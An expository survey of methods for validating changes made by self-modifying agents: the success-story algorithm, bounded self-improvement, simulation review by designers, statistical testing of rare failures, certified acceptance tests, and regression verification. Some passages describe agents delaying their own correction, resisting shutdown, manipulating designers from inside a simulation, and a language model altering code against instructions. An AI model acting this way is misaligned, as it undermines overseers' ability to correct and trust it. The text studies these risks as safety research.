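The success-story algorithm judges a change only after the agent has made it. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes an agent with a single life that never restarts. The agent's behaviour depends on a *policy*, typically a table of probabilities for choosing each action, and some of the actions change the policy. Before each change, the agent saves the old entries so that it can restore them.

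From time to time the agent runs a check. Let $R(t)$ be the total reward up to the present time $t$. Let $t'$ be the time of the last checkpoint still in force, and $t''$ the time of the one before it, or 0 if there is none. The agent keeps the changes it has made since $t'$ if

$$\frac{R(t)-R(t')}{t-t'} \;>\; \frac{R(t)-R(t'')}{t-t''}.$$

If the changes made since the latest checkpoint pass the comparison, the agent adds a new checkpoint and carries on. Otherwise it undoes them all, deletes that checkpoint and repeats the comparison one checkpoint further back. The right-hand side of the inequality includes the time since $t'$ as well as the time before it, so the inequality holds exactly when the agent has earned reward faster since $t'$ than it did between $t''$ and $t'$.

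Suppose an agent has earned 50 points by hour 100, when it makes change A. It has 130 points by hour 200, when it makes change B, and 190 by hour 300, when it runs the check. It has earned 0.6 points an hour since B and 0.7 since A, so it undoes B. The rate since A is higher than its lifetime average of about 0.63, so it keeps A.

If $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_V$ are the checkpoints that survive, the reward rate measured from each of them to the present is higher than the rate from the one before:

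$$\frac{R(t)}{t}<\frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1}<\dots<\frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}.$$

The algorithm is named after this success story. The reward rate includes the time the agent spends learning, so an hour of computation without reward lowers it like any other unrewarded hour.

In one experiment, the agent had to find up to seven goals in a maze of 23 by 23 squares. It wrote short programs out of instructions such as "step forward until the left side is free, then turn left". Whenever a program reached a goal, the agent raised the probabilities of the instructions in it, so that it would try similar programs sooner next time. This sometimes made later goals harder to find. After finding the fifth goal, for example, the agent favoured the shortest program for reaching it so strongly that it had trouble finding the sixth, which needed a different last instruction. When too little new reward came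 in, the algorithm undid some of these changes. This made the instruction the agent needed more likely again, and it found the sixth goal sooner.

Over the series of tasks, carrying its learning from each to the next, the agent needed 873,000 steps with the success-story algorithm and 1,820,000 without it. It kept only about 6% of its changes. The algorithm also made the agent less sensitive to how sharply it raised the probabilities. The agent solved every task at every setting Schmidhuber and colleagues tried when it used the algorithm, but failed on many goals at the larger settings without it.

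Mistakes did little harm in the maze because the agent returned to its starting position before each new program, and a program that hit a wall stopped. In the general algorithm, however, the agent restores its policy but not its environment.

The agent also tests each change only once, during the stretch of life that follows it. If the parcel company installs a better planner in November, the Christmas rush may still lower the reward rate, and the agent will go back to the old planner. Running both planners on the same simulated days avoids this mistake, but an agent with a single life can't try both on the same December. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has to generalise from a single experience, and they don't promise that it will find the best policy or improve at any particular speed.

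The routine that compares rates and undoes changes stays fixed throughout the agent's life, but the policy can influence when the routine runs. Schmidhuber and colleagues allow this because some changes take a long time to produce benefits, and nobody knows in advance how long to wait. However, a bad policy could stay in force by repeatedly delaying the routine, unless something outside the policy made it run.

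### Small changes and the limits of undoing them

Schmidhuber, who designed the Gödel machine, later argued against relying on proof. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) object that an agent's initial utility function could be wrong. An agent that proved all its changes served that function would then only get better at pursuing the wrong goal. They also complain that researchers usually ask whether an agent can prove that a finished candidate is good, which leaves out where candidates come from and how to build an agent that can evaluate one.

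Steunebrink gave the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, two further reasons: a proof may not apply in an environment nobody foresaw, and the agent will lack the time and energy to find the best possible action.

Much of this is also an objection to testing, since a scorer or a simulated environment can be wrong. As a remedy, Steunebrink and colleagues propose continuing to judge changes after the agent has made them, and having people teach the agent as it grows. They call this *experience-based AI* and cite an existing system, AERA, as a proof of concept.

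*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017) proposes that every change should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and reversible. The agent stores its knowledge in *granules*, very small pieces that still have some internal structure. It learns by adding granules and leaving the old ones in place, so it can remove a new one later. Each new granule is tentative, and its rating rises or falls with experience. For example, a parcel delivery planner might add a granule that predicts the bridge road will be slow after rain. If vans on that road keep arriving on time after rain, the rating falls and the planner stops relying on the granule.

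On this view, the agent doesn't have to prove anything about a change before making it. Steunebrink calls the evidence a "backward-looking" proof, which builds up as the agent gains experience. He also asks for "simulation before commitment", so that the agent doesn't have to learn only from real-world mistakes.

The agent can't delete certain basic drives that its designers build in. Steunebrink and colleagues admit that careful programming can't rule out every way an agent could get around a drive, such as by altering its own hardware. So they want to test how well the agent understands its constraints and whether it has come to value them.

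Undoing a change can replace proof only if it also undoes most of the harm. Suppose a change has probability $p$ of being bad. If it is bad, it costs $h$ a day until the agent removes it after $d$ days, and it does further damage $D$ that remains afterwards. The expected loss from trying the change is

$$p\,(hd+D).$$

Small changes usually keep $h$ low, and frequent checks keep $d$ low, but neither reduces $D$ once the damage has happened. The faulty parcel planner loses no points on ordinary days, then loses 10,000 in one day. An agent that checks every evening will restore the old planner that night, but at 0.80 points a day, the old planner needs 12,500 days, or about 34 years, to earn the lost points back.

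It can also be unclear what to undo, because when several hundred granules contribute to a decision, a bad result may not show which of them caused it. The success-story algorithm avoids this problem by undoing every change since the checkpoint, including any good ones. An agent that removes one granule at a time keeps more of what it has learned, but it may leave behind granules that made sense only with the one it removed.

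A change may also prevent its own reversal, by erasing the saved copy of the old program or by making the agent resist correction. Steunebrink is mainly concerned with the second danger. He says that the agent's ethical constraints must become stable before it can stop someone, by force or by persuasion, from pressing the off-switch. He calls the point when it gains this ability the "deadline of control", and people have to complete the teaching before then. Reversibility therefore protects people only up to the deadline. Someone has to decide from the agent's behaviour before the deadline that the teaching is complete, and they can't correct a wrong decision afterwards.

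### Showing designers a simulated future

Hibbard (2012), in *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, proposes that human designers study an agent in a simulation before letting anything like it act in the real world. Damage in the simulation is never permanent, because the designers can start it again. The designers examine what happened and decide whether they like it, so the agent doesn't choose its own successor.

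The system needs a model of the world, and Hibbard assigns this task to a program that observes people and objects but takes no actions. The model also has to cover how people respond to an AI, so while the program observes, many separate AI systems of roughly human ability, which he assumes to be safe, interact with people. From the recorded history $h$, the program selects the model $q$ that maximises

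$$P(h\mid q)\cdot 4^{-|q|},$$

where $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ would produce that history, and $|q|$ is the length of $q$ in bits. This is a length penalty too, applied to the model of the world and not to the candidate. A model that is one bit longer wins only if it makes the history more than four times as probable. Hibbard shows that a computer could find the best model in a finite time, but he doesn't have a practical way to do it.

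The designers then run the proposed agent in this model up to a chosen date. They do this many times because the model is partly random and the runs turn out differently. Afterwards, they can explore the results on a map, moving forwards and backwards in time, much as meteorologists do with a simulated storm. They can also compute statistics, such as how healthy or wealthy people are at the end.

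These runs show the future that the agent expects to produce by pursuing its utility function, though Hibbard doesn't claim that they predict the actual future accurately. The runs are useful if the function is flawed, which was what worried Steunebrink and colleagues about proof. A designer who sees that the simulated people are miserable can reject the function without knowing beforehand what was wrong with it.

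The simulation will miss a different kind of fault, which comes from errors in the agent's model of the world. In Hibbard's equations, the agent plans with the same model that generates its simulated world, so only chance can upset its plans. In reality, an agent with a mistaken model might cause a disaster it didn't expect, and this disaster wouldn't appear in any of the runs.

Hibbard also considers whether the agent might influence the people studying it. The model may contain enough information for the agent to work out that it is in a simulation. It could then offer to work for the designers in the real world if they changed the simulation in its favour. To prevent this, he sets the agent's utility to zero after the end date, and the designers look at nothing until the run has finished. By then, the agent has nothing to gain from the offer. The utility function must also refer only to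 the simulated world, or the agent would have a reason to manipulate people in the real one.

An agent with nothing to gain after the cutoff will behave differently as that date approaches, so the designers have to run the simulation beyond the period that interests them. Hibbard expects the greatest danger to come from the human users, who may want to release the agent to act for them in the real world, and he doesn't claim that his precautions are sufficient.

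## What random test runs can establish

A modest number of test runs is often enough to show which of two programs usually does better. Ruling out a rare disaster takes many more, sometimes more than anyone could run.

### Testing both programs in the same environments

Take two planners whose scores vary because some days are harder than others. Let $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_Q$ be the standard deviations of their scores, which measure how much the scores vary, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. A correlation near 1 means that both planners do well and badly on the same days. If the agent tests both on the same $n$ days, the variance of the average difference is

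$$\frac{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_Q^2-2\rho\,\sigma_P\sigma_Q}{n}.$$

If it tests them on different days, the last term disappears.

Suppose that both standard deviations are 0.10, the correlation $\rho$ is 0.98, and $Q$ is really 0.02 better. The agent wants its estimate of this gain to have a typical error of 0.005. It needs 800 days for each program if the two run on different days, and 16 if they run on the same days. When both scores vary equally, pairing multiplies the number of days needed by $1-\rho$. Pairing therefore helps most when the change to a program is small, because the old and new versions will usually do badly on the same days. Chance events in the simulation should match too, so that a van that breaks down for $P$ also breaks down for $Q$.

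One test counts only the tasks that one program passes and the other fails. If the two programs are equally good, each of these tasks is like a fair coin toss, and $Q$ would win nine or more out of ten by luck about 1% of the time. Wu and colleagues use this test in one of their experiments.

### How many runs a comparison of averages needs

Suppose every difference $U(Q,e)-U(P,e)$ lies within a range of width $R$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, says that the average of $n$ independent differences is wrong by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/R^2}$. To keep this probability below $\delta$, it is enough to have

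$$n\;\ge\;\frac{R^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

If scores run from 0 to 1, the differences run from −1 to 1 and $R$ is 2. An agent that wants to be 95% sure of the mean difference to within 0.01 then needs about 74,000 runs. Halving that margin takes four times as many runs, but raising the confidence takes relatively few more because $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm.

The bound uses only the range, so the lower variance that comes from pairing doesn't tighten it. A method that estimates the variance from the sample usually needs far fewer runs, but it can fail badly in the parcel example, where $Q$ beats $P$ by exactly 0.02 on every ordinary day. A sample of only ordinary days shows no variance, so anyone relying on that estimate alone would be certain after a few runs that $Q$ is better.

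Hoeffding's bound avoids this mistake but requires an impractical number of runs. A single failure loses 10,000 points, so $R$ is about 10,000, and the agent would need about 29 billion runs to estimate the mean difference to within 0.08, roughly the size of the true difference.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

The agent can do much better if it knows that $Q$ either gains 0.02 or fails and loses about 10,000, because then it only needs to estimate how often $Q$ fails. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. This falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. So after $n$ runs without a failure, the agent can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

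In the parcel example, the true rate is 1 in 100,000, and $Q$ is better than $P$ only if the rate is below about 1 in 500,000.

| Test runs | Chance of missing the failure | Failure rate ruled out if no run fails (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | above 1 in 33 |
| 10,000 | 90% | above 1 in 3,300 |
| 300,000 | 5% | above 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,500,000 | about 1 in 3 million | above 1 in 500,000 |

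Finding the fault takes fewer runs than showing that there is no serious fault. With 300,000 runs, the agent has a 95% chance of seeing $Q$ fail, and one failure in that many runs is enough to pull $Q$'s average below $P$'s. But if no run fails, the agent can't conclude that $Q$ is better, since a failure rate of 1 in 200,000 would also fit the results and would make $Q$ worse. To conclude that $Q$ is better, the agent needs about 1.5 million runs without a failure.

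The number of clean runs needed grows in proportion to the damage a failure could do. If a failure could lose 10 million points, the agent would need 1.5 billion clean runs to justify the same gain of 0.02. If the agent can't put an upper bound on the damage, no number of clean runs is enough.

### The dispute over failure probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰⁰

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky distrusts statistical tests of dangerous changes because small risks accumulate. If an agent modified itself a billion times, and each change carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a catastrophe would be almost certain. Proofs don't add a new risk with each change, because if the axioms are true, everything the agent proves from them is also true.

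A commenter under the post objected that many statistical methods produce something close to a proof, such as a bound of $10^{-100}$ on the probability of failure. A defender of the post asked what method could do this for optimisation problems in general without trying $10^{100}$ examples. Even that many examples would help only if their distribution matched, to a hundred decimal places, the distribution of situations the agent would later meet.

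The critic replied that the number of samples needed depends on the kind of guarantee. If the samples are close to independent, far fewer than $10^{100}$ are enough to show with confidence $1-10^{-100}$ that two means differ by at most 0.01. For $R=2$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=10^{-100}$, Hoeffding's bound gives about 4.6 million runs, only 63 times as many as for 95% confidence.

However, this confidence applies to the average, and the defender asked about the failure rate. If the agent makes those 4.6 million runs and none fails, it can conclude at the same confidence level only that failures are rarer than about 1 in 20,000. Even if the agent is practically certain of this, the program it is running could still destroy something next year.

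The critic also pointed out that if a problem has no structure that statistical methods can use, nobody can prove anything about it either. The defender said he would accept a failure probability of $10^{-100}$ from any source if the assumptions behind it were true, but he doubted that they would be. The only way he could see to reach a probability that low was to start from components that rarely fail, such as transistors, and prove that the whole program still works if any one instruction goes wrong. This combines a measured failure rate with a proof about the program's structure.

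Another participant observed that even a program that only proves theorems runs on hardware that fails far more often than once in $10^{100}$ times. So neither method is that reliable. The defender's point about the distribution is harder to answer, because more test runs don't make the simulated days more like real ones.

### Very low failure rates in safety engineering

Engineers who build computers for aircraft and nuclear reactors met the same problem earlier. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider systems that must have a failure probability of about $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ on a mission of one to ten hours. A probability of $10^{-9}$ over ten hours means one failure in about 10 billion hours, so engineers testing a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for it to fail. With 10,000 copies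 running at once, they would still wait 114 years, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

Extrapolating from the bugs that engineers have already fixed does not make the testing short enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli use records of a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

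Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program, which then vote on each answer. If each version fails on one in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about 3 in $10^{12}$ inputs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independent errors would produce. A self-modifying agent that kept $P$ running as a check on $Q$ would have even less reason to assume independence, because it usually makes $Q$ by editing $P$.

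Testing can also fail to reveal such a link. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than independence predicts. Engineers who tested the system for a century would probably never see a shared failure, and they might take this as evidence of independence.

Programs that receive inputs less often are easier to test. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so a ten-hour flight gives it hundreds of thousands of chances to fail. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target, if each test took a tenth of a second. They set such programs aside because their paper is about real-time systems, and engineers don't usually count programs this slow as real-time. They also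 consider the figure optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone has to check each answer.

The parcel planner might be one of these easier cases. If each simulated day takes a tenth of a second to run, 1.5 million of them take less than two days on one computer, while the same number of real delivery days would take over 4,000 years. If each simulated day takes an hour, they would take about 170 years. So how far an agent can reduce the failure rate depends heavily on how fast its simulator runs. But a faster simulator usually omits more details, and rare failures may depend on them.

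Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that scientific grounds support only fairly modest claims of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 nonetheless recommends probabilistic testing, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate the very highest levels of reliability.

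Butler and Finelli also don't show that proof would do better. Experiments can't compare formal verification with other methods at very low failure rates, because the comparison would itself need an impossible amount of testing. They say engineers must choose between the methods by extrapolation or by arguments that don't rest on experiments.

### Choosing among many candidates

Testing also becomes less reliable when the agent tries many candidates. If a search program produces 1,000 changes, none of which helps, and the agent tests each at a 5% error rate, the agent will accept about 50 of them.

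The candidate with the highest score may just be the luckiest. If each of 1,000 candidates has an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks, their scores will average 50, but the best will typically score about 66. That score is almost no guide to how the candidate will do on other tasks. The more programs the agent can choose from, the more runs it needs before it can trust the best score.

The agent can correct for this by picking the winner on one set of tasks and then running it on *held-out tests*, which are environments that the agent has not used to produce or select it. The lucky candidate will probably score about 50 on these, and a test with a 5% error rate will wrongly accept it only 5% of the time, however many rivals it beat.

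A held-out test loses this advantage once its results influence the search. If the winner fails and the agent keeps trying other candidates on the same tasks until one passes, it is again choosing the luckiest. The agent needs new environments for the next candidate, or some other way to make the new result independent of its earlier choices.

Even with fresh environments every time, errors accumulate. If the agent confirms 40 useless candidates one after another and wrongly accepts each with probability 5%, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 87%. To prevent this, the agent can set a total error budget $\delta$ and divide it among the tests. The chance of any false acceptance is at most the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the tests are independent. With a fixed number of tests $K$, the agent can give each one $\delta/K$. If it doesn't know how many there will be, it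 can give test number $k$ an allowance of

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

These allowances add up to at most $\delta$, however long the agent continues. If $\delta$ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

A commenter in another discussion of MIRI's research pointed out that the total risk can stay small if the risk shrinks with each change. If the chance of disaster is 0.01 at the first change, 0.001 at the second and so on, the total stays below 2%. Someone replied by asking why the chances should fall. The chance of a false acceptance falls because the agent demands stronger evidence each time.

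The number of runs a test needs grows slowly as its allowed chance of error shrinks. Dividing a 5% chance of error equally among 1,000 tests makes each test's share 1,000 times smaller, but under Hoeffding's bound each test needs slightly less than three times as many runs.

### Statistical Gödel Machines

Wu and colleagues combine held-out confirmation with an error budget. The proposer can use all past results and try any number of candidates on development tests, but only the final held-out comparison counts as evidence for switching.

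Once the proposer has chosen a candidate $Q$, the agent freezes both programs, the scorer, the sampling method and the statistical test. It sets aside the next part of the error budget before it sees any confirmation results. It then runs the paired tests, and installs $Q$ only if the evidence is strong enough and it has checked that the program it is installing is the one it tested. A failed or interrupted attempt still uses up its part of the budget, and restarting the system doesn't reset the count. No candidate can change the scorer, the confirmation data, the test or the budget record, which belong to a protected part of the system.

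Wu and colleagues call sufficient evidence for a switch a *certificate*. A certificate is valid if a candidate that is no improvement would obtain one with probability at most $\alpha_k$, the allowance for attempt $k$, given everything that happened before that attempt. Their main theorem is that if every certificate is valid and the allowances add up to at most $\delta$, the chance that the agent ever makes a false acceptance is at most $\delta$. The proof just adds up the chances of a false acceptance at each attempt. The bound holds for any number of bad candidates in any order, even if the proposer adapts to earlier results.

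If the scorer and the environment distribution also stay the same, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average score of the current program never falls. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the score will ever rise, since an agent that refuses every successor also satisfies it.

Each candidate must be strictly better, to keep small losses from adding up. A looser rule might accept any candidate that is at most half a point worse, but twenty such changes could lower the score by ten points. Jean Feng and colleagues studied this gradual decline, which they call *bio-creep*, in medical prediction software. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that work as a main forerunner of their own.

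### A certificate based on betting

Any valid test can supply the certificate. One version in the paper works like a series of bets. The agent starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets a fraction $\lambda$ of it on $Q$ in every paired run. Let $X_i$ be the difference in score on run $i$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. After $n$ runs, the stake is

$$E_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i).$$

If $Q$ is no better than $P$, the bets are at best fair, so the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that it *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, by Ville's inequality. To limit the chance of wrongly accepting $Q$ to 5%, the agent accepts it only when the stake reaches 20. If the agent bets a quarter of its stake each time and $Q$ gains a full point on every run, the stake reaches 20 in 14 runs.

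The limit covers the whole series of bets, so the agent can check the stake after any run and stop as soon as it is high enough. Hoeffding's bound doesn't allow this, because it applies to a number of runs fixed in advance. If the agent checked that bound after every run and stopped at the first favourable result, each check would be another chance to stop on a lucky result, and the real error rate would exceed the stated one.

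The agent has to choose $\lambda$ in advance. Large bets make its stake grow quickly when $Q$ is much better, but can make it shrink when $Q$ is only slightly better. In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, each observation was +1 or −1 and the agent bet 20% of its stake. With bets of this size, the stake tends to shrink over time if $Q$ gains less than about 0.10 per run on average, even though $Q$ is better. The agent can also divide its stake among several values of $\lambda$, provided it fixes the shares beforehand.

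### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, the program estimates areas under curves by cutting them into intervals. A candidate changes the number of intervals, and its score is the share of 36 curves whose areas it estimates accurately enough. Wu and colleagues had already computed every answer, so they knew the true effect of each change, while the agent saw only random samples. They simulated 2,000 histories of 40 rounds for each of several rules. Under every rule except the one that rejects everything, a candidate first had to do better than the current program on a screening test of eight paired runs. The results below are for an error tolerance of 0.001.

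| Acceptance rule | Histories with a false acceptance | Average final score | Paired runs per history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening test only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirm each candidate at 5% | 0 | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirm with a total budget of 5% | 0 | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirmation removed the false acceptances, all of which had come from histories with at least one change that lowered the score. But it raised the final score by less than two percentage points and took about nine times as many runs. The total budget had no advantage here over a separate 5% test for each candidate. With a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, the screening test alone made no mistakes and reached the same final score as the two rules that add confirmation.

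The second experiment used invented improvements whose sizes Wu and colleagues could set. This time the total budget made a difference. With it, 0.15% to 0.20% of histories had a false acceptance, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when the agent confirmed each candidate at 5%. Even these higher rates are much lower than 87%, because the screening test stopped most useless candidates and the betting test made fewer errors than its limit allowed.

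Nearly all the mistakes the budget prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect. Harmful changes were already very rare under the separate tests. The agent with a budget also missed more real improvements. It finished with a lower score in all four settings and used more test runs. When the larger improvements in the mix were worth only 0.10 each, it accepted about 0.3 good changes per history, compared with 1.3 for the other agent, and its final score was about a quarter of the other agent's.

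The shrinking allowances explain part of this. With at most 512 runs per candidate, the betting test detected a gain of 0.10 about 29% of the time at an allowance of 5%, but less than 5% of the time at the allowance for the tenth attempt. Wu and colleagues calculate that no test could detect that gain more than 15% of the time with that allowance and that many runs, so a better certificate would have helped only a little.

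They also prove that under conditions like these, an agent that goes on forever will almost certainly accept only a finite number of changes. With 512 runs that each come out +1 or −1, even a perfect record has a small fixed probability of happening by luck. Once the error allowance for a candidate falls below that probability, even a perfect record isn't enough for acceptance. An agent can avoid this by giving later candidates more runs. Starting a new budget whenever the old one runs low would break the lifetime limit on false acceptances.

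The last experiment used a real learning system, a neural network that sorts photographs into 100 classes. In each round, Wu and colleagues trained three copies of the current network at different learning rates, picked the one that did best on a development set, and compared it with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images.

In the first round, the winner was right 3,941 times when its parent was wrong and wrong 954 times when its parent was right, so the agent accepted it. On the final images, which played no part in any decision, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. In the second round, the winner had gained 0.43 percentage points on the development set. But on the confirmation images it was right 401 times when its parent was wrong and wrong 405 times when its parent was right, so the agent rejected it. It was only 0.04 percentage points more accurate than its parent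 on the final images, so rejecting it gave up almost no accuracy.

Each confirmation took about half a minute, compared with roughly four hours for all the training, so careful testing adds little to the total time for this kind of system. But the experiment involved only two decisions, too few to measure an error rate, and an ordinary 5% test would have led to the same decisions.

The confirmation images also came from the same pool both times. Wu and colleagues show that fresh random draws keep the certificate valid for average accuracy *on that pool*. An agent that received feedback for long enough could learn the pool's peculiarities and keep improving on it without improving on other images.

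Wu and colleagues no longer count the accepted changes from their longer learning experiments as certified. The average gain from one of these changes looked large, but when they recalculated the lower limit on the true gain under plausible assumptions, the limit was below zero.

### The certificate and the parcel planner

The theorem limits how often the agent accepts a candidate with a lower or equal *average* score. Wu and colleagues state that it doesn't limit the size of rare catastrophic losses. Whether the theorem protects the parcel company therefore depends on how the scorer treats a failure.

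If the scorer counts the full loss of 10,000, the agent has to divide all differences by about 10,000 to fit them between −1 and 1, which shrinks an ordinary day's gain to 2 millionths. An agent that bets three quarters of its stake on each run then needs about 2 million runs without a failure for the stake to reach 20, and a single failure cuts the stake to a quarter of its value. If it bets nearly everything, it needs about 1.5 million runs, the same number as under the rule of three.

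Suppose instead that the scorer counts anything below zero as zero, to keep scores between 0 and 1. A failure now lowers the score by 0.80 points, and $Q$ has a higher average on this scale. With the same bets of three quarters, the agent accepts it after 202 clean runs. The certificate is valid for the altered score, but the company has installed a planner that is worse by its own standards. Wu and colleagues warn that cutting off extreme values can change which program has the higher average.

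With the full loss included, the agent can test $Q$ properly, but the two planners return the same routes in nearly all of its 1.5 million runs. It could use those runs better by testing more often on days when the planners might behave differently.

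## Using logical analysis to find where two programs differ

A *divergent case* is an environment or input on which the current program and the candidate behave differently. Suppose the parcel agent can describe a set $D$ of days and prove that the candidate $Q$ returns the same routes as the current program $P$ on every day outside $D$. Then every divergent case lies in $D$, so the agent can do nearly all of its test runs on days in $D$.

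### Splitting the expected difference

Write $\Delta(e)$ for the difference in score $U(Q,e)-U(P,e)$, and $\Pr(D)$ for the probability that a day falls in $D$. The expected difference splits into a part from inside $D$ and a part from outside it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\Pr(D)\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mid D]+\bigl(1-\Pr(D)\bigr)\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mid\text{not }D].$$

Outside $D$ the routes are the same, so only speed can make the scores differ. In the example, speed is worth 0.02 a day.

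Suppose $Q$ is faster because of a new routine that can change the routes only when a bridge is closed and every van is full. The days when this is true make up $D$, and they occur 1 day in 1,000. The current planner never fails, so $Q$ can't fail on a day when it returns the same routes, and all its failures must be in $D$. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 over all days is therefore 1 in 100 inside $D$. The mean difference inside $D$ is about −100 points, which contributes −0.10 to the mean difference over all days. The gain in speed contributes 0.02, so $Q$ is worse by about 0.08 points.

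At a failure rate of 1%, the agent has a 95% chance of seeing a failure within 300 runs inside $D$. With random days it would need 300,000. If the agent makes 1,500 runs inside $D$ and none fails, the rule of three puts the failure rate there below 1 in 500, and so below 1 in 500,000 over all days, which is the rate at which $Q$ breaks even. Random testing needs 1.5 million clean runs to show this. In general, to show with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is below $r$, the agent needs about

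$$n\approx\frac{3\,\Pr(D)}{r}$$

clean runs inside $D$.

These runs have to be a fair sample of the days in $D$, which the agent can get by generating random days and keeping those that meet the condition about the bridge and the vans. It has to generate about 1.5 million days to collect 1,500, but checking the condition takes far less time than planning and simulating the deliveries. If each simulated day takes an hour, the test runs take about two months, compared with about 170 years to simulate all 1.5 million days.

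The proof also makes the agent less dependent on its environment distribution. If the bridge closes ten times as often as the simulator assumes, $D$ may be ten times as likely and the overall failure rate ten times as high. But the two programs still choose the same routes outside $D$, however often each kind of day occurs.

The proof may not rule out that $Q$ sometimes runs forever. Many tools prove only *partial equivalence*, which *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions* (Strichman and Veitsman, 2016) defines as equal outputs on equal inputs whenever both programs finish. A planner that hung on a rare day outside $D$ would pass. The agent can limit the damage by stopping $Q$ after a fixed time and running $P$ instead, so a hang causes only a delay. A modest number of random runs can then measure the average gain in speed.

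### From a changed line to a divergent case

In 2013, Böhme, Oliveira and Roychoudhury, in *Partition-Based Regression Verification*, used a tiny program to show how an analysis can find divergent cases. In slightly different notation, it reads:

```
i = read_input()
a = 0
result = 0
i = i              # new version: i = i + 1
if i > 0:
    a = a + 1
if a > 0:
    result = i
print(result)
```

The programmer wants the new version to print $i+1$ for positive inputs and to behave as before for all others.

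The analysis starts by comparing the text of the two programs. Only one line has changed, and the tool traces which later lines depend on it. Here they all do, but in a large program this step can rule out most of the code. The agent should make the comparison itself, even if whoever proposed the edit has described it. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) describes a system in which a language model fills gaps in a program and is told not to alter its logic. The model sometimes altered it anyway, so the system now first compares the returned code with the original.

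The next step is *symbolic execution*, running a program with a symbol such as $i$ in place of a number. At each branch, the tool follows both paths and records the condition for taking each. The old version prints 0 if $i\le 0$, and $i$ otherwise. The new version prints 0 if $i+1\le 0$, and $i+1$ otherwise.

The tool then passes these conditions to a *solver*, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or shows that none exist. For each pair of paths, the tool uses the solver to check whether any whole-number input makes the programs follow those paths and produce different outputs.

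| Path in old version | Path in new version | Inputs that follow both | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $i\le 0$ | $i+1\le 0$ | all below 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $i\le 0$ | $i+1>0$ | only 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $i>0$ | $i+1>0$ | all above 0 | $i$ | $i+1$ |
| $i>0$ | $i+1\le 0$ | none | – | – |

The two versions agree on every negative number, and $D$ contains 0 and all the positive numbers. The programmer wanted the change for positive numbers, so the only fault is at 0. Testing the inputs −1 and 1 would execute every path through both versions but reveal only the intended difference. The fault appears only where the same branch goes one way in the old version and the other way in the new one.

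The tool that Böhme and colleagues built starts by running both versions on a random input, without first listing all the paths. It works out which conditions led to the result and extends the result to all inputs that meet the same conditions. Then it reverses the conditions one at a time and uses the solver to find an input outside the region already covered. If time runs out, the tool keeps what it has proved so far. An agent could put all the unexplored inputs in $D$.

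Böhme and colleagues tried their tool on 83 versions of five programs, ranging from 20 to nearly 5,000 lines. They compared it with a method that explores only the new version, along paths that pass through changed code. Their tool found harmful changes in 48% more pairs of versions and took 63% less time on average. In one program, a developer's attempt to fix a bug had introduced another. The tool took 88 seconds to produce an input that exposed the new bug, which had gone unreported for two months and unfixed for twelve.

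Böhme and colleagues recognised this as a bug by comparing the outputs with those of a later, corrected version. A self-modifying agent has no corrected version to compare with, so it needs the scorer to determine whether a divergent case makes $Q$ better or worse. They also say their experiments don't show that the method works on large programs, because it has the usual limits of symbolic execution.

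### Loops and unchanged routines

Loops are one of these limits. Symbolic execution treats each number of repetitions as a separate path, so a planner that loops over its parcels has one path for one parcel, another for two, and so on. *Regression verification*, proving that two versions of a program are equivalent or differ only in a specified way, can cover all these paths at once by induction.

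Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014), in *Automating Regression Verification*, illustrate this with two ways of adding the numbers from 1 to $n$. The old function calls itself and then adds $n$, so $g(n)=g(n-1)+n$, with $g(0)=0$. The new function carries a running total $s$, so $h(n,s)=h(n-1,\,n+s)$, with $h(0,s)=s$. They are linked by the relation

$$g(n)+s=h(n,s).$$

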